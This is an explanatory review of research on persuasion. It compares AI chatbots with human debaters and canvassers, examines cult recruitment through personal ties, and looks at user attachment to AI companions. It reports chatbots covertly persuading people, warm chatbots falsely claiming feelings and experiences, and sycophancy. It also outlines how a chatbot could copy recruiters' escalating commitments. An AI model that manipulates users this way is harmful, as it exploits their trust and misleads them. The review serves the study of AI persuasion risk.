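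In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising with a coaching tool. It let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but were only 1.0 point more persuasive than before, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their 4.1-point gap with the AI is based only on the AI's results in the same experiment. Calculated the same way, the debaters' gap before coaching was 6.0 points.

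The third experiment used canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They did slightly worse than the debaters. This may be weak evidence of how good they are at their job, since they were typing about policy instead of talking about a charity.

The fourth experiment was closer to the canvassers' work. Participants talked with a canvasser or an AI about Save the Children, for which the same firm had once raised over £800,000, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people gave something after talking with the AI, but most of the difference came from donors giving larger amounts. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, using concrete facts.

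### Slowing the AI down

A human debater in the first experiment took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, the researchers added a throttled version to the second experiment, which took about 92 seconds to send each reply of about 55 words.

Throttling made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive, leaving it with no lead over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). People stayed for about as many turns as with the full-speed AI, so the drop in persuasion did not come from their leaving early.

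Because participants were randomly assigned to the full-speed or the throttled AI, there is good evidence that the limits caused the loss, but it is less clear which effect of the limits mattered. Throttling meant fewer words, longer waits, and a drop in checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Someone who waits a minute and a half for a reply may lose interest, or use the time to think of an objection.

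People's ratings of the conversation suggest that the AI persuaded them through its claims. Throttling lowered ratings of the AI's argument strength and of how much people had learned by nearly 12 points out of 100, but lowered ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only 6 or 7. However, people gave these ratings after the conversation, and someone who has just changed their mind may credit the arguments even if something else persuaded them.

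The comparison with the debaters complicates the explanation. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies that coached debaters made between four and five. The throttled AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Either the debaters chose better facts, or the long waits made the AI less persuasive and offset the benefit of its extra facts.

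### What the number of claims can explain

Claim density is the number of checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. Across the 13 groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, which included both people and versions of the AI, average claim density accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect (*R²* = 0.89). The fit was about as good among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone.

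The calculation uses the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 predicts the same gain as going from 20 to 40, and each additional claim is associated with a smaller gain than the last. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, with an *R²* of 0.75.

A close fit between group averages does not prove that claims change minds, because the groups also differed in other ways, any of which could produce the same pattern. Elite debaters made more claims than lay people, but they also reasoned better and had more money at stake. The AI made the most claims, but it also wrote more and faster. Averaging also removes the variation between individuals, so 13 averages can lie almost on a straight line even if the number of claims poorly predicts whether a particular person will be persuaded.

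The *Science* study provides somewhat better evidence, because researchers randomly assigned the instructions that made the models use more or fewer facts. Each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. But besides changing the number of claims, instructions to use facts can make a chatbot sound more confident or leave it less room for moral appeals.

Unlike these correlations, throttling was an intervention, but it changed speed and length as well as the number of claims. The cleanest test would randomly vary the number of claims while holding speed and length constant. No experiment here did that, but two sets of experiments removed the facts.

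In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI still reduced belief in conspiracy theories when the researchers warned people that it would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them. Replies about half as long also worked, which suggests that length is not essential. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

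PsyPost reports that the chatbots in Lin and colleagues' election experiments were less than half as persuasive when they could not use facts and evidence.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that this kind of test may exaggerate how much facts contribute, because banning them may make a model worse at conversation in general. Facts are also especially useful against conspiracy theories, which are claims about what happened. Evidence can refute the claim that the moon landing was faked more directly than it can settle how high taxes should be.

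### Where extra facts did not help

In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen and colleagues also gave newer models the instructions to use facts and found no overall benefit. The table shows the results for the models they tested in November 2025. Each figure is the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side on immigration or the minimum wage.

| Model | Told to use facts | Told only to persuade |
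|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Grok 4 | 13.7 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13.6 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5 | 11.0 | 20.4 |

The standard errors are between 2 and 5 points, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. GPT-5's loss is harder to attribute to chance, because GPT-4.1 dropped similarly in the earlier experiment, from 17.1 points to 12.7.

These results do not contradict the experiments that removed facts, because a chatbot told only to persuade still uses some. Together they suggest that a chatbot needs facts to persuade, but that pushing it to use more can leave less room for something else that persuades. For GPT-5, this may have been urging people to act, such as by phoning their representative. GPT-5 made these appeals far more often when it was not instructed to use facts, and conversations with more of them changed attitudes more. However, nobody randomised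 the appeals, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who already seems persuaded.

The advantage of facts also disappears when the aim is to get people to act. In petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, instructions to use facts about the issue raised support for a petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other instructions. But the two approaches raised signing by almost the same amount, about 12 and 13 percentage points.

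A second experiment compared eight strategies. Facts about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign, though they still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Conversations that people said they learned more from also changed attitudes more, but did not produce more signatures.

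A likely reason is that the existing supporters who provided most of the extra signatures did not need more evidence. The successful appeal for Save the Children also used facts, but these described what a donation would do, which gave people a reason to act. Facts about child poverty would mainly have shown them why the problem matters.

### Why arguments failed at the door

On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, the arguments-only immigration canvass would have moved opinion by half a point. The AI in the experiments with debaters and canvassers moved opinion by about 13 points. The two sets of experiments differed in topic, setting, number of claims and timing, and no study has varied all of these together.

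The lay people had no training, preparation or special knowledge, yet they moved strangers' opinions by 4.7 points, over a third of the AI's effect. So something about these experiments made persuasion easier for everyone, and that, rather than AI, explains a good part of the gap between doorstep canvassing and chatbots.

Topic probably explains some of the difference. The canvass measured both prejudice and policy views, while most of the AI experiments measured only policy views. Argyle and colleagues note that earlier research has found attitudes towards groups very hard to change, whereas information tends to have small but consistent effects on policy views. In the British refugee experiments, a chatbot that corrected people's factual errors had no detectable effect, even though participants were paid and answered straight away.

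But arguments can change views on immigration policy too. Chen and colleagues showed some people a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for lower university fees for unauthorised immigrants. Support rose by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for the chatbots. Fees for this group are a narrow issue that many people may never have considered, so a single argument could be new to them. Someone who has heard about immigration in every recent campaign is less likely to learn anything from a canvasser's general argument about it.

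The **setting** is also different. A paid participant has set aside time to talk, while a distracted voter at the door may hear an argument without taking it in. Arguments can still work at the door, as Working America's success in the Philadelphia primary shows.

The number of claims cannot explain why the canvass failed. Before coaching, the debaters made only about three checkable claims per conversation and moved opinion by 8.3 points. A canvasser could easily fit three such claims into a five-minute talk. The number of claims better explains why AI outperforms people in the same setting than why people do so much better in a paid session than at the door.

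Timing may be the most important difference. Participants in the AI experiments gave their second rating minutes after the conversation, while the canvass surveyed people about a week to several months later, which gave the effect time to fade. When the researchers contacted participants in the debater and canvasser experiments again, typically ten months later, they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. If they had measured opinion only then, they too would have concluded that human arguments have no effect.

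Participants in an AI experiment can also guess what the second rating is for, and some might raise it to please the researchers. The conspiracy experiments give some reason to doubt that this explains much, because telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference.

Differences in timing and setting, and to a lesser extent topic, therefore probably explain why arguments looked useless in door-to-door canvassing but effective online. The AI's ability to produce facts quickly then explains much of why it persuades better than people do. A chatbot's effect should look much smaller in a trial that recruits people who did not volunteer to discuss politics and surveys them weeks later. The same trial could show whether a few dozen facts have a larger lasting effect than three.

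### Typed conversations with strangers

All the conversations that compared AI with human experts were typed, which gives AI an advantage because it writes instantly. Speech would remove much of this advantage. A 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud, so a talking chatbot would have to either speak for far longer than most people would tolerate or make fewer claims. Human persuaders could also use their voices and faces, though research on listening and on video suggests that these may add less than expected.

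The experiments' rules slowed people down further. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, and could not start typing until the other person had replied. Campaign workers who text voters have no such restrictions. A debater with a file of ready-made answers might have closed part of the gap.

The participants were also volunteers from online panels, and some took part several times. In the *Science* study, they could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns. This suggests that they found the discussion interesting enough to continue, but it doesn't suggest that other people would start one.

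The human debaters were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, so they had to earn trust in 14 minutes. A friend, a doctor or a fellow churchgoer starts with that trust and may need very few facts.

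## Personal ties in recruitment to cults

Recruits to small religious groups often grow fond of the members before they believe the doctrine. Sociologists have used this to explain why people adopt beliefs that almost everyone around them rejects. If they are right, a recruiter who offers friendship and few facts can change a person's life far more than any chatbot has in an experiment. But this research is observational, since no study has randomly assigned people to befriend cult members.

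### Seven conditions for conversion

In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) proposed a model of conversion that the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* calls the most often cited in conversion research. From early 1962 to mid-1963, they observed a small group on the American West Coast that expected God to restore the world to the Garden of Eden by 1967. They disguised the group's name, but it was an early American branch of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church, whose members later became known as Moonies.

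Their model has seven conditions. The first three describe people before they meet the group.

1. **Tension:** the person has long felt an acute gap between the life they have and the life they want.
2. **A religious outlook:** the person explains problems in religious terms, not psychiatric or political ones.
3. **Seeking:** the person finds ordinary churches inadequate and is looking for something else.
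4. **A turning point:** the person meets the group just as old commitments are ending, for example after a move, a lost job or a failed degree.
5. **A bond with a member:** the person comes to like or love at least one believer, or already does.
6. **Weak outside ties:** nobody outside the group is both close enough to object and aware of what is happening.
7. **Intensive interaction:** the person has daily or even hourly contact with committed members, usually by living with them.

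Lofland and Stark thought that the first six conditions were enough for "verbal" conversion, in which someone sincerely professes the belief but does little about it. "Total" converts, who gave the group their time and money, also needed the seventh.

The model's fifth condition includes the claim that conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Lester, a graduate student, became strongly attached to the group's leader, whom the paper calls Miss Lee. Weeks after turning his life over to her, he still could not reconcile her doctrine with his intellect. Ties outside the group can also draw people away from it. A newly married student had begun to accept the doctrine, but the group embarrassed his wife, and one night he announced in tears that he was leaving. He still thought the message was probably true, and took months to stop believing it.

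Miss Lee's first five followers illustrate the last condition. They said they believed many months before they fully committed themselves. They made that commitment only after she moved into a house that two of them owned, a short walk from where two of the others lived.

The group had 21 converts by mid-1963, and Lofland and Stark had full information on 15. All 15 fitted the model, but this is weak support because they built the model from the same cases. They described several people who did not convert, but did not count the outsiders who met most of the conditions and stayed away.

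Lofland seems to have changed his mind about how widely the model applies. *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) reports that he suggested in 1966 that it was universal. By 1978, according to an encyclopedia entry by Breschel, Lofland was describing it as an example of how to develop a model for one particular movement.

### Do ties to members have to outweigh other ties?

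Later writers, including Everton in *Networks and Religion*, often reduce the 1965 study's model to a rule that people join when their ties to members outweigh their ties to outsiders. But the original paper does not measure the strength of anyone's ties, and it treats the bond with a member and the lack of outside ties as separate conditions. The rule is also easy to apply in a way that makes it impossible to refute. If we judge that the student's tie to his wife was stronger because he chose her over the group, no choice he made could have counted against the rule.

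Researchers therefore have to measure ties before they know who joins, or at least independently of that outcome. Vridar's *How Religious Cults and Terrorist Groups Attract Members* (2015) quotes an account by Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko of research on potential Unification Church recruits. Those who lost interest all reported stronger bonds with people outside the church than with members or other potential recruits. This fits the rule, but people with few close ties may differ in other ways. For example, someone who has just moved to a new city may have few friends and also want a new direction.

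Snow and Phillips tested the full model on a different movement, the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a form of Japanese Buddhism. Snow spent a year and a half in the movement as a convert in name only. The two also interviewed 15 core members and analysed a random sample of 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, 330 of which had enough detail to test several of the model's conditions.

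Most of the model fit the converts poorly. Only 22 percent had a religious outlook or had been seeking a religion before they joined. Many reported earlier problems, and 69 percent mentioned a spiritual one, such as a lack of purpose. But surveys showed that ordinary Americans had plenty of problems too, and some converts said they discovered theirs only after they started chanting. One man recalled thinking he was "pretty cool" before he joined and deciding afterwards that he had been a total loser.

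Turning points raised a similar difficulty. About 72 percent of the testimonies mentioned an event such as a divorce or a lost job, but converts seldom called these events turning points. They used the term for moments within the movement, such as a convention where their faith deepened. Snow and Phillips concluded that conversion changes how people remember their past, so a convert's life story is poor evidence of what caused the conversion.

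Weak outside ties were not necessary either. The movement encouraged members to stay close to family, colleagues and classmates, whom it saw as potential converts. Its teaching that people cause their own misfortunes also led some members to stop blaming their parents or roommates. Snow and Phillips suggest that isolation matters more in groups that live communally or have a bad reputation. Nichiren Shoshu's members lived in their own homes, and the movement worked hard to appear respectable.

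The evidence supported only the bond with a member and intensive interaction as factors in conversion. Friends had recruited 58 percent of the converts and relatives another 24 percent, and the rest seemed to form bonds after meeting members on the street. Greil and Rudy reached the same conclusion in *What Have We Learned from Process Models* after comparing ten case studies.

The evidence that these two conditions are essential lacks a comparison group, as does the evidence for the other five. Snow and Phillips rightly make this objection to Lofland and Stark, but it also applies to their own study. Their testimonies came mostly from committed members writing in a newspaper that was also used for recruiting. Intensive interaction also partly overlaps with the outcome, because someone who attends meetings several nights a week already counts as an active member.

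Recruits to one UFO group almost never formed close ties with members before joining, which is awkward for the claim that such bonds are essential to conversion. Snow and Phillips reply that these recruits had not really converted, because they already held the group's broad outlook. Snow and Machalek (1983) make a reasonable case for distinguishing between joining a group and converting to its beliefs. But if no one who joins without a bond counts as a convert, the claim becomes true by definition.

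### Cold calls and friends' living rooms

Mormon missionary records include people who said no, so they allow a comparison that the studies of converts do not. Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge obtained figures for all missionaries in Washington State in 1976 and 1977 and published them in 1980. The table gives the success rates as reported in *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* (2013), on the blog God Politics Baseball.

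| How missionaries made contact | Contacts that led to recruitment |
|---|---|
| Door to door, with no Mormon friend or relative involved | 0.1% |
| Referral by a Mormon whom the missionaries did not name | 7% |
| Referral by a Mormon whom the missionaries named | 8% |
| Meeting in the home of a Mormon friend or relative | about 50% |

Missionaries are 500 times as successful when they meet people in a friend's home, but the setting is probably not the only reason. Someone who accepts such an invitation is usually interested already, and the friend may have spent years encouraging that interest. An article in the church's magazine advised members to build friendships first and bring up religion later.

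Much of the gap between referrals and random doors seems to come from members choosing receptive friends. When missionaries did not name the Mormon who had suggested the contact, that person's recommendation could not persuade anyone, yet the success rate was still 70 times as high as at a random door. Naming the person added only one percentage point. Members may also have influenced their friends before the missionaries called.

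A low success rate can still produce many converts if missionaries knock on enough doors. At the rates in the table, knocking on 10,000 doors would yield 10 recruits, the same number as 20 meetings in friends' homes. Times and Seasons' *The Early Church, Social Networks, and Conversion* (2022) looked at 166 early Mormons in Kirtland, Ohio, whose records show how they first heard of the church. About 47 percent heard of it through missionaries or printed materials, though some of them may also have known members.

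David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson compared several movements in 1980. God Politics Baseball reports that every group except the Hare Krishnas had recruited more than half its members through friends or relatives, and several had recruited over 90 percent that way. The Hare Krishnas required members to cut their outside ties, so members had few friends to recruit and looked for strangers in public places instead.

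Everton considers recruitment through social ties close to a law of social science, but there are exceptions. Some researchers have found that China's illegal house churches recruit many strangers, although others report that 90 percent of rural Chinese Christians first encountered the religion through someone they knew. *Social Networks and Conversion* (Lewis, 2014) argues from data on several new religions that social networks are not always the main way people first encounter a movement, and that their importance changes as the movement develops.

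Personal ties may also help keep members from leaving. In a group that expected the end of the world, Stark and Bainbridge found that 14 percent of the leaders' direct relatives quit, compared with 25 percent of people related only to those relatives and two-thirds of members with no family in the group. The relatives would have lost more by leaving, but they may also have believed more strongly to begin with.

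### The brainwashing dispute

In November 1978 more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them by cyanide. The deaths strengthened a popular theory that cults controlled their members' minds. Barker notes in *Religious Movements* (1986) that it is not certain all the adults died willingly, and that several people were shot while trying to escape. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17. Jonestown therefore involved force and the killing of children as well as persuasion, and Barker reports that it differed in important ways from other new religions.

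The theory drew on the work of the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed people subjected to "thought reform" in Communist China. In a 1961 book, Lifton described features of environments intended to give total control over what people think, including control of communication, demands for confession and an ideology placed above personal experience. The clinical psychologist Margaret Singer, who worked with many former cult members, argued that cults used similar methods on people who did not realise what was happening to them.

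Sociologists mostly rejected this account. The strongest numbers came from Eileen Barker's study of the Unification Church in Britain. *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (Barker, 2011) describes how she followed more than a thousand people who agreed to attend one of the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to The Spectator's (1984) review of Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, 10 percent joined for more than a week and 4 percent were full-time members two years later. Other accounts of the book put the first figure at 8 percent. Barker reports that the psychiatrist Marc Galanter got very similar results with 104 workshop guests in the United States.

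These figures refute the claim that the church's techniques were irresistible or irreversible. Some parents believed this strongly enough to pay "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the faith. But the figures do not show that the workshops had little influence. Full-time members worked long hours without pay, and Barker, in *Living Divine Principle*, describes people giving up careers and possessions to sell literature or flowers on the street. If even half of the 4 percent would otherwise have returned to their old lives, a single workshop and what followed it had a very large effect on one guest in 50.

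Benjamin Zablocki, one of the few sociologists to defend the idea of brainwashing, shifted the argument in the 1990s from how people join to why some feel unable to leave. In his view, an intense group can make leaving so painful for its most committed members that they stay even when they would be better off outside. High drop-out among newcomers is weak evidence against this, because most newcomers never become that committed. But the members who remain may also be the people best suited to the life, and it is hard to tell whether someone stays because they want to or because they cannot leave.

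Each side had reason to distrust the other's evidence. Barker's review points out that supporters of the brainwashing theory rarely studied current members and relied heavily on former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed. People who left on their own were considerably less critical of the groups. Robbins argues in *Constructing cultist mind control* that much of the brainwashing charge came from the choice of words rather than from established facts about what the groups did.

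Critics accused Barker and other sociologists of being too close to the groups they studied. The Unification Church had invited Barker to study it and paid for conferences that some scholars attended and others thought scholars should boycott. Barker obtained separate funding, insisted on a full list of British members so that she could choose interviewees at random, and later testified in court both for and against such groups. These precautions reduce concern about bias, though people may behave differently when a sociologist is living with them.

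In the 1980s, the American Psychological Association appointed a task force on deceptive methods of persuasion, with Singer as chair. In 1987, one of the association's boards declined to accept the task force's report because it considered the work insufficiently rigorous. The board also said it did not have enough information to take a position on whether cults control their members.

Few researchers now defend the strong version of the brainwashing theory. CREST's *Twist how beliefs may come and go* calls "brainwashing" widely discredited, but accepts its occasional use as a metaphor for how committed members gradually become more obedient and see more of the world through the group's beliefs. The research is also hard to reconcile with the idea that only damaged people join. Barker's review found little sign in psychological tests that converts were unusually weak, and Psychiatric Times'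 *Clinical Update Cults* places most members within the normal range. It adds that stress and needs related to loneliness, such as a desire to belong, may make people more receptive.

### Separating influence from selection

In Nichiren Shoshu, 82 percent of recruits knew a member before they joined. If 82 percent of the people who never joined also knew a member, the figure would not be evidence that friendship affects joining. If only 5 percent did, friendship would predict joining very well, but a shared temperament could still explain both the friendship and the joining.

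A friend can also aid recruitment just by mentioning that the group exists. Snow and Phillips suggest that a personal bond conveys information, makes the message more credible and adds pressure to take it seriously. Only the added credibility and pressure are persuasion in the ordinary sense, and a poster could also provide the information.

Workshops pose the same problem, since every guest chose to go. A randomised trial would offer places to a random half of the people who asked to attend, then compare how many in each half were members two years later. It still would not separate the effect of the friendships from that of the lectures.

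Experiments on voting provide better evidence that personal ties affect what people do, though voting is a much smaller step than joining a cult. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote that included pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Of two randomly chosen groups of about 600,000 users each, one saw the reminder without the pictures and the other saw no reminder. Robert Bond and colleagues checked a sample of users against public voting records and reported in 2012 that the reminder with friends' pictures raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points, while the one without them had no detectable effect.

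In the 2018 midterms, an app called Outvote helped people text their friends to urge them to vote, and its makers randomised part of the system. Aaron Schein and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a friend's text raised turnout by several percentage points, but with a wide margin of error.

The Facebook result is more useful for understanding ties, because the two reminders differed only in whether friends appeared. Both experiments, however, concern mobilisation. Friends can evidently prompt people to do something they already consider worthwhile, but neither experiment shows that friends can lead someone to a new religion.

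### What a lone chatbot cannot supply

Recruitment in these studies combines affection, shared daily life, separation from critics, escalating commitments and status in a group. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, and a chatbot could supply some of them far more easily than others.

Affection is the easiest part of a personal tie for a chatbot to reproduce. Unification Church members gave workshop guests many compliments. The Spectator recounts that they told Barker in Liverpool that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco gave her a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". NCJRS (1989) summarises research in which recruits welcomed such warmth as a relief from loneliness. A chatbot can be warm to anyone at any hour, and some people do become attached to one. However, guests may value a member's attention more because the member gives up a weekend to be with them, whereas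 a chatbot gives up nothing.

A chatbot can supply only part of a shared daily life. Lofland and Stark's intensive interaction depended on members being available every day, or even every hour, to explain ordinary events as part of a battle between good and evil spirits. A chatbot could offer such explanations at more hours of the day than a housemate could. But it does not eat with the user, share the rent or notice when the user stays in bed. It also usually can't respond to a user's doubts until the user comes back, whereas believers in the communal houses were already there when a convert began to doubt.

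Workshops also limited contact with critics. Members did not leave guests alone, and Galanter observed group discussions in which committed members could discourage a dissenting view before anyone expressed it. A chatbot cannot keep sceptical relatives away from a user, but that may not be necessary. Several of Lofland and Stark's converts were cut off from criticism mainly because they kept their beliefs to themselves. One man was close to his mother in Germany but told her about his new faith only months after he had accepted it. Conversations with a chatbot are private by default, so a user's friends may not know there is anything to object to.

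Commitments in these groups usually grew by small steps. A newcomer to Nichiren Shoshu attended a discussion meeting, agreed to try chanting, went through a ceremony and installed the scroll at home. Later the newcomer helped recruit strangers and perhaps gave a testimony. Many experiments have found that people who agree to a small request are somewhat more likely to agree to a larger one, so the order of the steps may matter in itself. A chatbot could easily ask for a little more each week and remind the user of earlier promises.

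A chatbot would have more trouble making those commitments hard to abandon. CREST notes that long-standing members may have a spouse, children and a home in the group, and may have lost their old friends by joining it. Someone who stops talking to a chatbot might miss it badly, but would usually keep their home, their job and everyone they know.

A lone chatbot most clearly lacks a group's ability to give its members status. It can tell a user that he has a special mission, but it has no congregation to treat him as though he did. Miss Lee's followers expected to hold the best positions in God's kingdom because they had joined early, and they lived among people who expected the same. In Nichiren Shoshu, a member could become a junior leader, responsible for the newcomers he had recruited. Everton explains that groups also enforce their norms through reputation, since members who misbehave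 risk gossip and the loss of friends, whereas a user who breaks a promise to a chatbot disappoints nobody else.

If Lofland and Stark were right about the difference between verbal and total conversion, a chatbot should be better at changing what people say they believe than at getting them to reorganise their lives around it. That prediction applies to a chatbot acting alone. A chatbot that invited its users to meetings, or introduced them to each other, could rely on human members to provide shared meals and status and to make leaving difficult. It could also find likely recruits among far more strangers than missionaries could visit.

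## Attachment to chatbots as a route to influence

Recruiters for small religious groups offered newcomers affection and company, and many of those who stayed came to share the group's beliefs. A chatbot could influence people in the same way only if they became attached to it and the attachment made them easier to persuade. Several randomised trials have tested the first condition. There is much less evidence on the second, because most of these trials measured how people felt about the chatbot and collected little data on whether it could persuade them.

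### How many people use chatbots for company

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third said they had an AI companion, and 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but a survey can't show whether the AI made them lonelier or lonely people turned to it. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes similar results from an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of the young people with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

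The figure for adults is about the same, but much of the use is occasional. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the previous year, 33 percent had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. Only 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily, and most used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.

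Strong attachment is probably much rarer. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or over a million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

### Whether people become attached

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that all four of psychology's established markers of an attachment relationship appear among users of AI companions: wanting to be near someone, turning to them for comfort, drawing confidence from them, and feeling distress at separation. But people who seek out a companion may be unusually ready to form a bond, so trials that assign people to a chatbot provide better evidence of its effects.

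Kirk and colleagues altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make five versions that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The warmest joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults to a version, to conversations about either their emotional lives or UK policy, and to a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Participants talked with their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

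The table shows how much higher people scored with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones, in points on 0 to 100 scales.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Feeling connected to and understood by the chatbot | 10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Interest in AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Reliance, including acting on its advice | 2.7 |
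| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as more friend than tool | 14.5 |

Attachment peaked with the second-warmest version, and people liked the warmest version less. The typical model released in 2025 fell between the neutral and second-warmest versions, so ordinary chatbots may already be close to the level of warmth that produces the most attachment.

The novelty also wore off. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at parting grew over the same period. Kirk and colleagues see an early sign of dependence in the 23 percent of participants whose sadness rose while their enjoyment fell. They estimate that relationship-seeking AI adds one such person for every 23 who use it instead of a relationship-avoiding version. However, this is weak evidence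 of clinical dependence, because the method counts any rise or fall, however slight, and sadness rose mostly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access.

After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional health, loneliness or social connections. People who discussed their emotional lives ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

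OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of similar length, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topics.

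Emotional dependence was low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who used either voice, including the expressive one, ended the month slightly less dependent and less lonely than people who typed, after adjustment for time spent. The adjustment complicates this comparison because the voices made people talk for longer. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than a free choice of topic did.

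In a month-long trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. Fang and colleagues did not randomise the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to the extra use. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole trial, but there was no chatbot-free group to show whether ChatGPT was responsible. None of the four main outcomes measured participants' beliefs.

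Repeated contact may matter more than personalization in making people feel close to a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. People felt closer to it with each session. Closeness grew just as fast when the chatbot had no information about them as when it had their survey answers or summaries of earlier conversations.

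Chatbots can therefore create some attachment in a few minutes a day, even among people who did not choose a companion. Recruiters spent whole weekends with their guests, and no trial here gave people nearly that much contact. A chatbot could easily provide it, since AI companions are available at any hour for little or no money (*How AI Companionship Develops*, 2025).

### Whether attachment makes people easier to persuade

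*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that AI companions are likely to be more persuasive than standard chatbots because users are attached to their companions and tell them intimate things. This is a plausible conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to make a randomly chosen group of people more attached to a chatbot than the rest, then have the chatbot give everyone the same argument.

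Kirk and colleagues' trial came close to this. Each week, participants talked with the chatbot about moral dilemmas and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers left the results of these tasks for a separate paper.

The one reported change in belief was that, after a month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief a month later. But the relationship-seeking versions also expressed feelings and claimed experiences, which is evidence of consciousness, though misleading. People may have believed what the chatbot implied about itself without being attached to it.

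Reliance is closer to influence in the ordinary sense, since it includes whether people acted on the chatbot's advice, but the effect on it was under 3 points. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people became more willing to take the chatbot's advice as they grew closer to it. Closeness and willingness could both have risen because people got used to the chatbot and found it more competent.

A friendly manner alone does not seem to help. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK to judge a budget that experts had recommended for flood barriers in a fictional city. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For some people, it added greetings, praise and emojis. This friendly version lowered confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than a plain one, on a scale of 0 to 100, and people did not trust it more. When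 the friendly chatbot also related its answers to the person's work or hobbies, it was as persuasive as the plain one, but no more so. Whatever the chatbot's style, 54 to 60 percent of those who had approved the budget then rejected it.

Using emojis in a single conversation is a poor test of how a bond built over months affects persuasion. Still, the result resembles the one from human canvassers, whose skilled listening made people like them more but didn't make their story more persuasive. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, trust in the chatbot also rose for a month before it began covertly trying to persuade people, yet their opinions barely changed. Neither chatbot experiment tested people who would be upset to lose the chatbot, for whom the conjecture is most plausible.

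### Telling users what they want to hear

A sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Sycophancy is hard to separate from warmth. When Kirk and colleagues tested their model, its sycophancy score rose from 37 percent at the coldest setting to 89 percent at the warmest, though both settings were more extreme than any in the trial.

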